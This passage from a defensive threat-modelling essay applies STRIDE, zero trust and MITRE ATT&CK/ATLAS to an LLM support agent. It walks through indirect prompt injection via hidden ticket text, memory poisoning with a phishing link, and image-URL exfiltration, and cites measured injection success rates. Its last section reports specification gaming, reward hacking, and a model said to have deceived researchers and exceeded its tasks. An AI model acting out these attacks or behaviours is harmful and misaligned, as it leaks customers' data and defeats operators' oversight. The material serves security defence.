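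Many techniques can also violate the same property. An attacker could break the confidentiality of Anna's record with hidden text in a ticket, a forged tool server or a stolen employee account. The shop would need a different control for each: a credential limited to one customer's record, proof of the server's identity, and stronger logins for staff. A method that keeps only the best match for each threat, as the prompt in *AegisShield* (2025) does, could leave the shop with only one of these controls.

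### The procedure

Schechter, Ballard and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK*, a MITRE report, explain how to add ATT&CK to whatever threat modelling method a team already uses. Their process covers the diagram, the threats, the techniques and the mitigations. A team that also wants to use zero trust has to add the enforcement points and the logs. The full order is then:

1. Draw the data-flow diagram with its trust boundaries, and mark the parts whose failure would do the most harm.
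2. List the STRIDE threats for each element.
3. Attach techniques to each threat, from ATLAS where the model is involved and from ATT&CK for the ordinary computers and accounts around it.
4. Link the techniques into attack paths.
5. Give each step of each path a zero trust control, and name the component that enforces it.
6. Name the log that would show the control failing.
7. Record the residual risk.
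8. Repeat the work when the agent changes (a new tool, model or data source) or when a catalogue does.

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat model of robots controlled by language models, takes the flows that cross a trust boundary as its main unit of analysis and checks the elements at each end. Using this method at step 2 would save time, because only six of the support agent's nine flows cross a boundary. However, the team could miss the poisoned note, because flow 5, between the agent program and its memory, is one of the three that don't cross a boundary.

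At step 3, some threats won't match any technique. Schechter and colleagues advise keeping them, because a gap in the catalogue doesn't make an attack impossible.

Step 4 matters more for agents than for most software, because an agent can do harm through a series of permitted actions. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, considers missing such a series the main weakness of using STRIDE alone. A team can draw the paths as an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below. An OR node needs one of the steps beneath it, while an AND node needs all of them. The attack in which one ticket plants a false note and a later ticket exploits it is an AND node, so the shop can stop it by blocking either step.

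*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* traces chains across two or more trust boundaries and ties each to at least one published attack. This limits speculation but excludes chains that nobody has published. *ThreatForest* (2026) automates part of the work by using language model agents to generate the attack trees, then a search to match the steps to a catalogue of techniques.

### From techniques to controls

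For step 5, a team can find candidate controls in NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings* has more than 6,300 links between those controls and ATT&CK techniques. NIST's *ZTA Security Mapping Context and Terminology* explains how the agency linked the same controls to the functions of a zero trust architecture. For ATLAS, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) cites *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), which maps ATLAS threats to SP 800-53. A team can therefore go from a technique to a control, and from the control to the zero trust component that supports it.

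A function linked to a technique through a control may not help against that technique, though. In NIST's mapping, a function "supports" a control if it helps to achieve that control "in whole or in part". The function may achieve one part of the control while a different part stops the technique. NIST also deliberately left out weaker relationships, so a missing link does not prove that a function and a control are unrelated. The lookup gives the shop a list of ideas, and someone still has to check whether each one would have blocked the call for Anna's record.

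### The record for each threat

The team writes one record for each threat, and a path with four steps gets four linked records.

| Field | What the team writes | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Element | The part or flow in the diagram | The team can find the threat again after a redesign |
| Category | Every STRIDE property that fails | One category may suggest the wrong control |
| Technique and version | The identifier and catalogue release, or "none" | The team can see which records a new release affects |
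| Control | The rule that should stop this step | A tester can check it |
| Enforcement point | The component that applies the rule | A rule that exists only in the model's instructions is a request |
| Log | The entry that would show the control failing | Otherwise a failure may look like normal work |
| Residual risk | What can still go wrong, and who accepted it | Nobody mistakes a partial defence for a complete one |

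*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), which audits the source code of agent programs, uses a similar record. For each STRIDE threat, it lists the boundary, the data an attacker controls, the privileged operation that follows and the component in between. It splits tampering into two categories because a rule that cleans text before the model reads it does not protect against values the model produces afterwards. The two categories have different enforcement points, which is a good reason to give the enforcement point its own field.

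The audit also lists the threats it excluded and why. For example, it excludes repudiation because that concerns the integrity of audit logs, not the coding weaknesses under study. The shop should likewise record why it leaves any cells empty, so that later readers know the omissions were deliberate.

### Coverage

With these records, a team can calculate its coverage:

coverage = listed techniques with an enforced control / all listed techniques

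A control counts as enforced only if some component can block the action, so alerts and instructions to the model don't count. If the shop lists 20 techniques and enforces controls against 15, its coverage is 75%, and it can work on the other five next.

Coverage of 100% would not make the agent safe. The list contains only techniques that someone thought to include, and a team can raise its score by deleting the difficult ones. A control that stops half of all attempts also counts the same as one that stops nearly all of them.

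*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the agent only proposes actions, and an external system checks identity, policy, risk and attestation before any tool runs. Memory poisoning, conflicting policies and prompt injection still partly succeeded in every configuration tested, yet a team using this design could mark all three as covered.

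Some controls also prevent more attacks than others. External policy enforcement prevented a larger share of attacks than ordinary role-based permissions, by 6.2 percentage points. Most of the gain came from one rule, tenant binding, which ties each request to the customer whose data it may touch. Against a baseline that already had such a rule, the policy added only 2.3 points and wrongly refused about 4% of legitimate requests. If the support agent made two calls for each of 400 tickets a day, that rate would block about 32 legitimate calls a day. Ali and colleagues used synthetic or replayed tool calls, so their results don't show how a live agent would behave. The results still suggest that the shop should limit each ticket to its own customer's data before adding more elaborate controls.

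Coverage also doesn't measure whether controls fail together. Suppose coverage is 100%, and an attack has to get past three controls that each fail 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, the attack succeeds 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If all three controls rely on models that the same wording can fool, it could succeed up to 20% of the time.

### ISADM

Hasan and colleagues' ISADM is one of the most fully worked examples of joining these frameworks. It combines STRIDE, ATT&CK and D3FEND for use in banking and financial technology. It has nine main steps, which lead to a set of recommendations:

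1. Define the system and its scope.
2. Draw the data-flow diagram and list the STRIDE threats.
3. Search ATT&CK for groups that attack banks. Hasan and colleagues found 16.
4. Score each technique by how many of those groups use it.
5. Match ATT&CK tactics to STRIDE categories.
6. Do this for each subsystem, such as backups or cash machines.
7. Choose a threshold score. They used 5.
8. List the techniques that reach the threshold in each subsystem.
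9. Look up defences for them in D3FEND.

The ISADM paper applies the model to the 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. The attackers got in with phishing emails, stole credentials for the SWIFT payment network and ordered 35 transfers worth $951 million. Five transfers succeeded, and about $81 million disappeared through casinos in the Philippines. Malicious files (16) and phishing attachments (15) scored highest in ISADM, and the attackers used both. Stolen accounts (6) and deleted files (5) also reached the threshold.

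Hasan and colleagues make a sound argument for joining the frameworks. STRIDE alone, they argue, would have listed spoofing of the mail server without showing that phishing was likely, while ATT&CK alone would have produced a long list unconnected to the bank's systems. ISADM produces a short list of techniques linked to particular servers, with suggested defences such as opening email attachments in a sandbox first and allowing only approved programs on the SWIFT server.

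The case is weaker evidence that ISADM would have predicted the theft. Hasan and colleagues chose to analyse the mail server and the SWIFT server because they already knew the attackers had used them. One of the 16 groups, APT38, is linked to the theft itself, but removing it would lower any score by at most one point and hardly affect the ranking. A more serious problem is that at least a dozen techniques score higher than stolen accounts, which let the attackers order the transfers. A bank working down the list might have taken a long time to reach that technique.

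Their second case is the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, in which attackers exploited an unpatched web application and took data on about 147 million people. They score this case in words instead of numbers. They rate the exploit's frequency "High" in one place but elsewhere give it as an example of a rare technique with catastrophic effects. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested ISADM only on past incidents.

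They did not build it for agents, and the match between categories and tactics shows why it would need changes.

| STRIDE category | ATT&CK tactics in ISADM | Difficulty for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Initial Access, Credential Access | Ben sends the malicious ticket under his own name |
| Tampering | Execution, Persistence, Impact | The ticket arrives exactly as Ben wrote it |
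| Repudiation | Defense Evasion | MITRE has since split this tactic in two |
| Information disclosure | Collection, Exfiltration | Little, since the leak fits well |
| Denial of service | Impact | The budget may run out before any machine fails |
| Elevation of privilege | Privilege Escalation | A confused deputy already has the permissions |

The scoring would also need to change. Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) entered ATT&CK only in October 2026, so it would probably score below 5 and drop off the list. The shop could instead rank techniques by their ATLAS maturity grade and by how often they work in its own tests. D3FEND would help little at step 9 because its entry for indirect prompt injection has no links to defences yet. ISADM also has no step for linking techniques into paths and no field for the enforcement point, and an agent's threat model needs both.

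### Sorting MCP defences by where they can work

A scheme from November 2026 deals with the enforcement point directly. Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, take the ten risks in OWASP's MCP Top 10 and sort them by where someone could best address the root cause. That may be in the tool server, in a gateway between servers, or only in the protocol itself. They also rate how far anyone can trust the available control, using four questions:

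1. Can a unit test (an automatic check of one piece of code) prove that the control works?
2. Can an attacker bypass it without exploiting a bug?
3. Does it work predictably inside the server but fail against threats from outside?
4. Can an attacker get round it with encoding, new wording or the model's unpredictability?

A control gets high confidence if it passes the test and has no such bypass, medium if it is predictable only inside the server, and low if an attacker can get around it with persuasive language.

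| Where to act | Risks | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Exposed tokens, growing permissions, weak authentication | High |
| Server | Supply chain attacks, command injection | Medium |
| Gateway | Missing audit logs, unapproved servers | Medium |
| Protocol | Tool poisoning, subverted intent, over-shared context | Low |

Krakauer and Schaad add STRIDE categories for reference and find that a threat's category doesn't determine its confidence level. For example, exposed tokens and over-shared context are both information disclosure, but one has high confidence and the other low. A team therefore can't choose an enforcement point from the STRIDE category alone.

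One threat may also need several controls. Large tool responses can fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. A server can limit its own request rate with high confidence, and a gateway can monitor the total across servers with medium confidence. But MCP has no way to set a budget for each server's share of the window.

They tried the scheme on a company's file transfer server. It reliably rejected expired tokens, as predicted. An attempt to mark untrusted content with unique identifiers failed because MCP cannot carry or recognise them. The developers also chose not to mask sensitive fields because masking would have made the product less useful.

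This is one case, observed by people involved in it. Krakauer and Schaad say that anyone applying the questions will get the same answers, but they do not report testing this with a second analyst. The questions also produce only a confidence level. A medium level can mean either the server or the gateway, so an analyst still has to decide between them.

Their view of the protocol risks is probably too pessimistic for the shop. They write for people who build tool servers, and they leave out defences in the agent program. The shop controls both the agent program and the enforcement point, so it can still limit permissions for each ticket. Changing the protocol might also achieve less than they hope, because the model would still read the marked content alongside its instructions.

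They also point out that relying on a model to interpret security rules conflicts with zero trust, which is another reason to leave the policy decision to ordinary code.

### Existing methods for agents

As of December 2026, no published method appears to join STRIDE, zero trust and ATT&CK or ATLAS for AI agents, though several come close. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* uses STRIDE with both ATT&CK and ATLAS, but it covers robots and does not give a zero trust control for each step. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) starts from a STRIDE analysis of a healthcare assistant, combines ATLAS with OWASP's list of risks for language models, and builds trees that show attacks and defences together. Huang and colleagues base their trust boundaries on zero trust principles and apply STRIDE to MCP, but they take their threats from lists other than MITRE's.

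The eight-step procedure therefore combines parts that different teams have used separately, and its users should expect problems in how the parts fit together.

### Starting from the system or from known attacks

A team can begin with its own diagram and ask what could happen, or begin with a catalogue and ask which recorded attacks apply. Schechter and colleagues call these approaches theory and evidence, and recommend using both. An attack that is possible in the system and has happened elsewhere gets high priority. If only one of these is true, the attack gets medium priority.

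They demonstrate this on a fictional ankle monitor that warns of strokes. For the part that runs in the cloud, they found 17 techniques only by reasoning from the system, 3 only from recorded attacks and 9 from both. The proportions mean little because the example is made up, but either approach alone would have missed some techniques. They give the theft of patient data over Bluetooth medium priority because it meets six of their seven criteria for a plausible attack but only one of five for a documented one.

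Starting from the system is better when the design is new or few incidents are on record, and both are true of agents, but this approach depends on the team's imagination. Starting from known attacks is better for common components with a long history, or when time is short. For the support agent, the shop should reason from the diagram about the model, its memory and its tool calls, and use ATT&CK first for staff accounts and servers. Since attacks on agents may go unnoticed, the shop should consider how much damage a medium-priority attack could do before putting it off.

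Known attacks can also expose mistakes in the diagram. Dehghantanha lists an ATLAS technique called False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071), in which an attacker plants a false entry in the material a model searches for answers. For the shop, that material is the help documents. A team that tried to place this technique on the diagram would notice that it leaves out the people who write them.

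## What does the joined model show for one agent?

Before the shop applies the eight-step procedure, it needs to correct the support agent's diagram by adding the people who write the help documents. This adds one outside party (2 STRIDE cells) and one flow (3 cells), so the team has 66 cells to check instead of 61. Failures in the customer records and the outgoing email would do the most harm.

Companies build agents like this one. *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It* (Stevens, 2026) describes an agent that reads tickets, queries a company database and sends email, a composite of setups from consulting work. Each tool usually has an owner and its own access review, but often nobody is responsible for the chain of tools, through which a customer's text can steer both the database query and who receives the email.

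### Ten threat records

The first table lists ten of the shop's records, each with its threat, place in the diagram, STRIDE categories and technique. Identifiers beginning with AML come from the July 2026 ATLAS file. The others come from ATT&CK version 20, which MITRE has since updated to 20.1.

| Threat | Element | STRIDE category | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket makes the agent email Anna's record to Ben | Flows 2 and 7 | Information disclosure, elevation of privilege | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001, T1698), exfiltration through a tool (AML.T0086) |
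| A false note makes the agent send customers a harmful link | Agent memory, flow 9 | Tampering, spoofing | Memory poisoning (AML.T0080.000), manipulation of trusted output (AML.T0067) |
| A note carries Anna's data into Ben's ticket | Agent memory | Information disclosure | Data leakage (AML.T0057) |
| An edited help document misleads every reply | Help documents | Tampering | Poisoning of retrieved documents (AML.T0070) |
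| An altered email tool secretly copies messages to an attacker | Tool server | Tampering, information disclosure | Tool poisoning (AML.T0110.001), supply chain compromise (T1195) |
| An attacker finds the agent's credential in a settings file | Agent program | Information disclosure, spoofing | Credentials from agent configuration (AML.T0083) |
| An attacker forges the sender of an emailed ticket | Customer | Spoofing | Social engineering (T1684) |
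| An attacker logs in as an employee | Employee | Spoofing, repudiation, elevation of privilege | Valid accounts (T1078) |
| An employee denies asking for an abusive email | Employee | Repudiation | None |
| A ticket sets off a very long run of tool calls | Agent program | Denial of service | Tool invocation (AML.T0053) |

The second table completes the records. "Gateway" means the shop's policy enforcement point on flow 7, in front of the tool server.

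| Threat | Control | Enforcement point | Log entry that shows a failure | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak through a ticket | Credential for the author's record only | Gateway | Record's owner is not the ticket's author | Exceptions made by staff, such as gifts |
| Harmful link | Separate memory, list of approved links | Memory store, gateway | Unapproved web address in a sent email | Lies that need no link |
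| Data carried in notes | Separate memory, customer labels | Memory store, gateway | Note's customer is not the ticket's author | Missing or wrong labels |
| Edited help document | A second employee approves each edit | Document store | Edit without an approval | The second employee misses it |
| Altered email tool | Only the recipient in the approved call | Mail server | Extra recipient | A tool that alters the text instead |
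| Stolen credential | Five-minute lifetime, calls only through the gateway | Tool server | Call from another route | Theft of a credential still in use |
| Forged sender | Replies only to the address on file | Gateway | Failed check of the sender's domain | The attacker also controls the mailbox |
| Stolen employee account | Login with a hardware key | Login service | Login from an unknown device | Theft of a session after login |
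| Denied request | No call without a named requester | Gateway | Call with no requester | Employees who share an account |
| Long run of tool calls | At most 20 calls per ticket | Gateway | Ticket with more than 20 calls | Many tickets from many accounts |

The altered email tool shows why the enforcement point needs its own column. MITRE gives the example of a tool that sends the requested message but silently adds a blind-copy recipient. It grades the technique Realized. The gateway would receive a normal request to email Anna, because the tool adds the extra recipient afterwards. Only the mail server, which comes after the tool, can compare the message's recipients with the approved call.

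A team that copied the ATT&CK number for the forged sender from ATLAS would be using an outdated one. ATLAS's Impersonation technique links to T1656, but according to Positive Technologies, ATT&CK version 19 made Impersonation and Email Spoofing sub-techniques of a new technique, T1684.

### One attack, step by step

Ben logs in to the shop's website and writes that his parcel is late. Below the message he adds an instruction in invisible characters for the agent to look up customer 3377, who is Anna, and email him her details.

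1. The ticket reaches the ticket store through flow 1. ATLAS calls this Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093), and its description includes service desks and ticketing systems among the possible targets.
2. The agent program copies the ticket into the model's input. If the model follows the hidden line, the indirect prompt injection has worked.
3. The model proposes reading record 3377, and the tool server returns it. This is the collection of data through an agent's tools (AML.T0085.001).
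4. The model proposes an email to Ben containing Anna's name, address and orders. This is exfiltration through a tool, which MITRE also grades Realized.

In an attack tree, the lookup and the email sit under an AND node, so the shop can stop the leak by blocking either one. If it blocks neither, the leak depends on whether the model follows the hidden line, which will vary between attempts.

### The chance of at least one success

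Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 200, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A model that resists 99 attacks in 100 would probably leak a record to an attacker who sends 200 tickets.

The shop can check whether 1% is realistic against the results of a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

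Developers publish similar figures for newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a benchmark that Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks submitted to its competitions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives rates from OpenAI's own tests of three models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of the three. The last column below shows the formula's result for each rate.

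| Test | Success per attempt | At least one success in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, competition | 0.5% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 3.77% | Over 99.9% |
| All models, tool-use scenarios in the competition | 4.82% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, competition | 8.5% | Over 99.9% |

So 1% is within the measured range, though high for the best recent model. The 18% is rough because Anthropic rounds to one decimal place, and a reported rate of 0.1% could mean anything from about 10% to 26% over 200 attempts.

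### Why the shop's own rate could differ

Attackers in the competition had some advantages that Ben would not have. They saw the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

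In another respect, Ben's task is easier than that of the competition's attackers, because he doesn't need to hide anything from the user. He receives the stolen data himself, and no employee reads the agent's answer. Without the concealment requirement, the success rates in the competition would have been higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, nearly twice its official success rate, and more robust models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so 1% to 3% of the time.

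The averages also include all the failed experiments that came before a working attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally fooled, at least half worked again. For an attacker who already has a working attack, p is therefore closer to 50% than to 1%, and at 50%, three attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. The attacker might find such an attack by practising on an imitation of the agent, or use someone else's. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on 9 models.

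The attacker's effort matters as much as the choice of model. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on tool-using agents running Fable 5.1 had a 0.0% success rate, even after 15 attempts. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and none was written for Fable 5.1. Anthropic also reports a test with an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, or 12.80% when Anthropic added probes that scan tool results for injected instructions. This attacker had far more help than Ben would get, and coding is a different setting, but the gap between 0.0% and 56.87% is too wide for the shop to rely on any one number.

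In that test, Anthropic's safety classifiers rerouted about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Without the probes, every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The shop may therefore be testing one model but using another for some tickets. In Gray Swan's tool-use scenarios, the classifiers rerouted fewer than 10% of requests.

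OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past a model's safety training, so this finding doesn't give a value of p for hidden text in a ticket.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula holds only if every attempt has the same, independent chance of success, and the measured results don't fit that assumption well. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its graphical interface, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With p = 17.8%, the formula gives a more than 99% chance of at least one success after 24 attempts. The measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

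Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1 shows the same pattern. The attacker had ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and without safeguards 2.64% of attempts succeeded. The formula predicts at least one success in about 23% of scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 10, or 9%.

The likely explanation is that attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and almost never in others, so successes cluster. Suppose half of all agents have p = 2% and the other half have p = 0. The average is 1%, for which the formula gives an 87% chance of a leak over 200 attempts. But 98% of the first group would leak and none of the second, which is 49% overall. When the rate varies between agents, putting the average rate into the formula always overstates the average chance of a leak.

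This doesn't help the shop much, because it has one agent and doesn't know which group that agent belongs to. It would have to estimate p from its own test tickets. Even if 100 test attacks all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence).

The shop can also reduce n, the number of attempts. With a limit of five tickets per customer per week, 200 attempts would take Ben 40 weeks. However, attackers can spread requests over several accounts, and limits may not help against attacks that need few requests, according to MITRE's entry on rate limits (AML.M0004). A limit therefore gives somebody more time to notice an attack, but the shop still needs a control that works when the model fails.

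### Rule A: email only the ticket's author

Rule A fails here because Ben is the ticket's author. The rule allows the agent to send email only to the address on file for the author, which seems sensible because thieves usually want data sent to an address of their own. The gateway compares the recipient with Ben's address, finds a match and lets Anna's record through.

The shop should still keep Rule A. Suppose an attacker edits a help document so that the agent, while answering Anna's ticket, sends her record to an outside address. The agent has good reason to read her record for that ticket, so a limit on reading would not help, but Rule A would block the email.

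### Rule B: a credential for one record

Rule B is the narrow credential from the zero trust analysis. It is issued for each ticket and is valid only for the ticket author's record, so the gateway refuses the hijacked agent's request for record 3377, even at p = 100%.

A service separate from the agent should issue the narrow credential after the customer logs in. Stevens assumes that code running inside the agent's process can use any credential the process holds, and treats checks inside that process as protection only against a misled model. If the agent program held a credential for every record and filtered its own requests, an attacker who ran code in that process could skip the filter. In Stevens's design, the company backend could issue the credential, since it sets the user and the task before it calls the agent.

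Stevens also has the agent use a read-only database tool. That protects the data from changes but doesn't limit whose data the agent reads, so a shop with a similar tool would need Rule B as well.

Rule B is much easier to test than the model. A short script can imitate a hijacked agent and request Anna's record with the credential for Ben's ticket. The gateway follows fixed rules, so once it refuses this request, it will keep refusing it unless someone changes the code or the policy. The team can rerun the script after every change without paying for any model calls.

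Refusals are also useful evidence. At p = 1%, an attacker who sends 200 tickets would cause about two lookups that Rule B refuses and that would otherwise have been leaks. Each refusal comes with a ticket number and the name of the account behind it.

### A poisoned note sends a harmful link

Both rules apply to one request at a time, but the agent's memory lasts across requests. Suppose that instead of requesting data, the hidden line in Ben's ticket makes the agent save a note saying that customers who want a refund should fill in a form at a web address. Ben owns the address, and the form asks for card details.

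A week later, Anna asks for a refund. The agent reads her record, as Rule B permits, and emails her, as Rule A permits. The email contains Ben's link. The harm is in the email's content, which neither rule covers.

One success could now send the link to up to 20 customers a day until someone deletes the note, assuming the agent handles 400 tickets a day and 5% of them are about refunds. Ben needs to get a suspicious ticket past the model only once, because after that the instruction comes from the agent's own memory and looks like a shop policy.

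A variation on this attack also steals data. In LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077), which ATLAS describes, a model's answer includes an image stored on the attacker's server, with private data written into the image's web address. Ben's note could tell the agent to add such an image to every reply. If Anna's mail program loads images automatically, it sends her data to Ben's server as soon as she opens the message, even though the agent has emailed only Anna.

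### A note carries data between customers

In the second case, which needs no link, the agent saves a note with Anna's new address and a description of her order while handling her ticket. It might do this in case she writes again, or because Ben told it in an earlier ticket to keep such details for every customer. Later, Ben uses hidden text to ask for a copy of the agent's recent notes.

During Ben's ticket, the gateway receives the agent's requests to read Ben's record and send him an email. It receives no request for Anna's record, because the agent already read that during her ticket, when it was allowed to. Each request is legitimate, but the leak happens as data flows from one request to the next.

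A little notation shows the gap. Let R(a) be the record of customer a, and M the agent's memory. Under Rule B, the customer data that the model can see during a's ticket is:

R(a) ∪ M

Rule B limits the first part to a single customer but does not restrict M, which may contain text from everyone's earlier tickets. An email to Ben can therefore include anything the agent has written down about Anna.

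### Keeping memory apart

The most direct remedy is to split the memory by customer. Ordinary code, not the model, uses the login to select that customer's separate set of notes, M(a). During Ben's ticket the model receives R(Ben) ∪ M(Ben), which contains nothing about Anna unless an employee or Ben himself put it there. This stops the second case and also prevents Ben from planting a note that the agent will read during Anna's ticket.

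The drawback is that the agent can no longer use what it learns from one customer, such as news of a courier strike, to help another. An employee could add such facts to the help documents, where a second person approves each edit.

In its entry on memory hardening (AML.M0031), MITRE recommends this kind of separation and advises watching for agents that repeatedly update their own memory. It also recommends recording the source of every note and keeping earlier versions known to be good, so that the shop can quarantine or undo everything that came from Ben's tickets.

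Emailed tickets need an extra restriction. If an attacker forges Anna's address, the shop's system will treat the message as hers. Rule A sends the reply to Anna's real address, so the attacker learns nothing. But the forged ticket could still leave a false note in the agent's memory of Anna, where the agent could read it the next time she writes. The simplest fix is to let the agent save notes only when the customer has logged in.

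### Labels and links

Separate memory also makes data labels more practical. The model's output has to carry the labels of everything it read, so shared notes could put dozens of customers' labels on almost every email. With separate notes, an ordinary reply to Ben carries only Ben's, and the gateway can let it through.

The label becomes informative in unusual cases. Suppose an employee lets the agent open Anna's record during Ben's ticket because Anna bought Ben a gift. Everything the model writes from then on carries both customers' labels, and the gateway can hold the email until the employee has read it. The agent program should also store both labels with any note it saves from that ticket. Otherwise Anna's details would enter the agent's memory about Ben as if they were his.

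To block harmful links, the gateway can check the text of each email before it reaches the mail system. It would allow only web addresses on the shop's own site and its couriers' sites. Sending emails as plain text removes the image trick. MITRE advises that such checks should run outside the agent (AML.M0033, on validating inputs and outputs). This is sound advice here because hidden text can make a model overlook a link but has no effect on the gateway's list of allowed sites.

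An attacker can get around a list of approved sites. Some websites have pages that forward visitors to any address, so a link can begin on an approved site and end on Ben's. The email could also give a telephone number or ask the customer to reply with card details. The shop could go further and limit the model to choosing among replies that employees have written, with ordinary code adding the links. That would leave the attacker little to manipulate, but customers with unusual problems would get worse answers.

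### What each framework contributed

STRIDE led the analysis to memory because it requires analysts to consider tampering and information disclosure for every data store, even if they have never heard of memory poisoning. The cases above fall under those two categories, but the categories don't show that a note written during one ticket can do harm in another.

ATLAS filled in much of that. Its memory technique describes changes that persist into future sessions, and its entries on trusted output and rendered images replaced a vague worry about "bad replies" with specific things a tester can try. Apart from providing an identifier for Ben's ticket, ATT&CK helped less with analysing the model than with the ordinary threats around it, such as stolen employee accounts and altered software.

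Zero trust supplied the strongest control, Rule B, and the principle that a component outside the agent should enforce it. Its weakness in this example was that it judged each request separately, so both memory cases passed. Applying the same principle to memory, by treating each note as a resource with its own access rule, fixes most of this weakness.

Following the attack from start to finish showed that Rule A would fail, because the thief and the ticket's author were the same person. None of the frameworks showed this. A team that filled in the tables but skipped the attack paths could easily have chosen Rule A and marked the threat as controlled.

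### Residual risk

With all these controls in place, Ben can no longer get Anna's record by writing a clever ticket, provided that the login, the gateway and the memory store work as designed. Several risks remain for the shop to accept or reduce further:

- **False statements.** A ticket can still make the agent promise Ben a refund he isn't due, or give him wrong advice. Only the model's resistance protects against this, so p still matters. The shop can limit the damage by having a separate system approve refunds.
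- **Stolen customer accounts.** Someone who logs in as Anna can read her record and notes, and the rules will treat all of it as legitimate.
- **Text that customers pass on.** Anna may paste a scammer's message into her own ticket. Any instruction in it then runs with Anna's rights and can enter her notes.
- **Exceptions.** Employees still have to decide when a ticket may involve a second customer's record, because Rule B cannot.

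The shop should record who accepted each of these risks and, for the first one, the measured value of p, the model and the date of the test. The provider may replace the model, or send some requests to an older one, without the shop changing anything. If that happens, Rule B would still work as before, but the shop would have to measure p again.

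## Which agent risks lie outside all three frameworks?

Nearly all of the shop's ten records start with someone breaking a rule or misusing access, such as Ben with his hidden text. The three frameworks share this starting point. ATT&CK and ATLAS list what attackers do, and zero trust checks whether a requester is allowed the access it requests. STRIDE is a partial exception, because Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat included accidents. But its six categories are all failures of security properties, and an agent can do harm without violating any of those properties.

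Suppose the shop judges the support agent by how many tickets it closes, and the agent starts closing them with polite emails while customers are still waiting for their parcels. It reads only permitted records and writes only to the right customers. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, calls this specification gaming. It gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts.

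### Agents that exceed their task

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. OpenAI had designed the model to perform more complex tasks without human help (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model acted beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The episode shows that a model can exceed its task with no attacker present, but internal tests don't show how often a customer's agent would do so.

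Models from more than one company take shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four companies on multi-step tasks that they could cheat on, for example by skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that grade the work. The rate of cheating varied by model, with a low of 0%, so the choice of model affects this risk too.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, calls the more serious cases "control incidents". (“Super intelligence” is the US administration's name for AI.) In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If Ben's hidden text makes the agent email him Anna's record, the leak is not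 a control incident, because prompt injection is the primary cause. It would be one if the model had looked up Anna's record unprompted.

These two leaks would look identical in the log of tool calls. To tell them apart, someone has to read the model's entire input, including the ticket, the notes and the help documents. If it contains no instruction to fetch Anna's record, blocking Ben's account will not prevent a repeat.

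### Treating the agent as a possible insider

Zero trust already treats every party as a possible insider threat, so when an agent tries something it isn't allowed to do, the reason doesn't matter. Rule B stops the support agent from reading Anna's record during Ben's ticket, whether the idea came from Ben or from the model. The gateway's log is also a check on an agent that misreports its work, because the agent doesn't write that log.

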